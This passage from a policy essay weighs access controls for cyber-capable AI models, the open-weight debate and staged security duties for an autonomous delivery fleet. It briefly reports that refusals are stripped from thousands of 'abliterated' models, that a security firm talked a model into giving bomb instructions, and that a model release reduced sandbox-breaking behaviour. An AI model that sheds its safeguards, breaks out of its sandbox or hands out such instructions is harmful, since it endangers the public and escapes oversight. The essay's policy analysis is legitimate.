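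Vetting is also awkward. Justicz got into Blue with a photograph of his driving licence, and a determined criminal could probably do the same, but stricter checks shut out honest people. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) aims to decide on applications to its basic tier within two days. That tier covers incident response and checking suspected flaws, which is most of what the delivery firm needs. For the tier that allows attack tools, an in-house team has to show, among other things, a recognised security certificate, a published account of its security or a bug-bounty programme at least a year old. The target for that tier is two weeks, but reviews were taking longer. A smaller testing firm without industry credentials must have been in business for a year. Anthropic can also withdraw access at its sole discretion.

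Better filters would reduce the conflict between security and development. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's public model Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than its predecessor in early testing, and that the company considers the safeguards equally robust. If Anthropic is right, many of the earlier blocks did not stop an attacker.

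Restricting access to models like Mythos is meant to give defenders a head start. Anthropic predicted in June that other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months, so the value of the delay depends on how many flaws defenders repair in the meantime. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports a count by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck, who found that 217 of the 5,276 confirmed flaws in Anthropic's public register, or about 4%, were listed as fixed after seven months. This understates the benefit, because the register leaves out most of what partners repaired in their own code. Mozilla, for instance, fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. Open-source projects, though, are clearly short of people to write and check repairs, and money might help with that where admitting more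 flaw-finders would not. OpenAI has promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and technical help, and Anthropic has promised $35 million in credits for open-source security.

Open-weight models avoid the vetting. Hugging Face relied on one after commercial filters blocked its investigation of a break-in. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers in July not to prohibit such models, arguing that defenders need capabilities comparable to the attackers'. Many of the signatories also have a commercial interest, because they sell chips, computing or services that open models use.

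Anybody who has a model's parameters can remove its safeguards. Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", which means that their refusals have been removed. The security firm Mindgard took a week to get Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 to offer bomb instructions and attack plans, using only conversation. Developers can close a misused account, but they cannot recall a model that someone has downloaded. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputes the claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop.

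A ban on today's open-weight models would do little to stop attackers, who already have copies, and would take away the one tool a small firm can use without permission. The case against a ban is much weaker for a future model that is far better at attacking than anything already public. Delaying the release of such a model while defenders use it first seems worthwhile, provided that the developer publishes its criteria, decides by a deadline and hears appeals. The developer should also let firms enrol before an incident, because even a two-day wait is too long during a break-in. Deciding which models are "far better" takes judgement, and the American government makes its own decision in secret tests. Its June order also directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which are among the least likely to pass a long application, get access to defensive tools.

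### The delivery firm at 10, 100 and 1,000 vans

A regulator could combine these choices into stages. Earlier, $50,000 a year spent on protecting the update server halved a 1% annual chance of a breach costing $20,000 per van. With $N$ vans, the expected saving is

$$0.5 \times 0.01 \times N \times \$20{,}000 = \$100N.$$

The programme pays for itself at 500 vans, or at 250 if outsiders lose as much as the firm does. The table also assumes an outside security test costs $40,000 a year, regardless of fleet size.

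| | 10 vans | 100 vans | 1,000 vans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly saving from the $50,000 programme | $1,000 | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Cost per van of a $40,000 outside test | $4,000 | $400 | $40 |
| Permission to operate | Sandbox with limits on district and speed | Approval with a change plan | The same, plus continuous monitoring |
| Who tests the security | The firm, and attackers whom the authority pays | An outside assessor, yearly | An outside assessor, yearly and after major changes |
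| Reports | Incidents and near misses | The same | The same, plus timed exercises |

Some duties should apply from the first van. One hijacked van can kill a pedestrian whether the firm owns ten or 1,000, so every van needs signed updates, its own credentials and a braking controller that an attacker cannot reach remotely. The agent should be able to change only the order it is handling. These duties mostly add design costs, which are lowest before the firm has built anything. Requiring the $50,000 programme of a ten-van firm, however, would cost $5,000 per van to save $100.

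At 100 vans the firm serves customers in several districts and probably has more than one supplier. It should now keep a parts list, release updates in stages and join a shared monitoring centre. An outside assessor should test both the vans and the agent by attacking them. The test costs $400 per van, which is affordable but not trivial. Requiring it at 100 vans is a judgement, and a regulator more worried about pedestrians than about start-ups could reasonably require it at 50.

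In a fleet of 1,000 vans, a single breach could block a city's streets. The firm should pay for the full server programme, keep somebody on call at all hours and show in exercises how fast it can halt a bad update. It could split the fleet into separate groups so that no server reaches more than a few hundred vans. Monthly retraining should still go ahead under the change plan, because withholding a better model also endangers people.

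The arithmetic treats a breach as equally likely at every fleet size, but bigger fleets attract more capable attackers, which is a reason to start the expensive duties below 250 vans. Fleet size also has to mean the number of vans that share a server, whoever owns them. A courier company whose ten vans get their updates from a maker serving 1,000 faces the risk of the larger fleet, and the maker should carry the corresponding duties.
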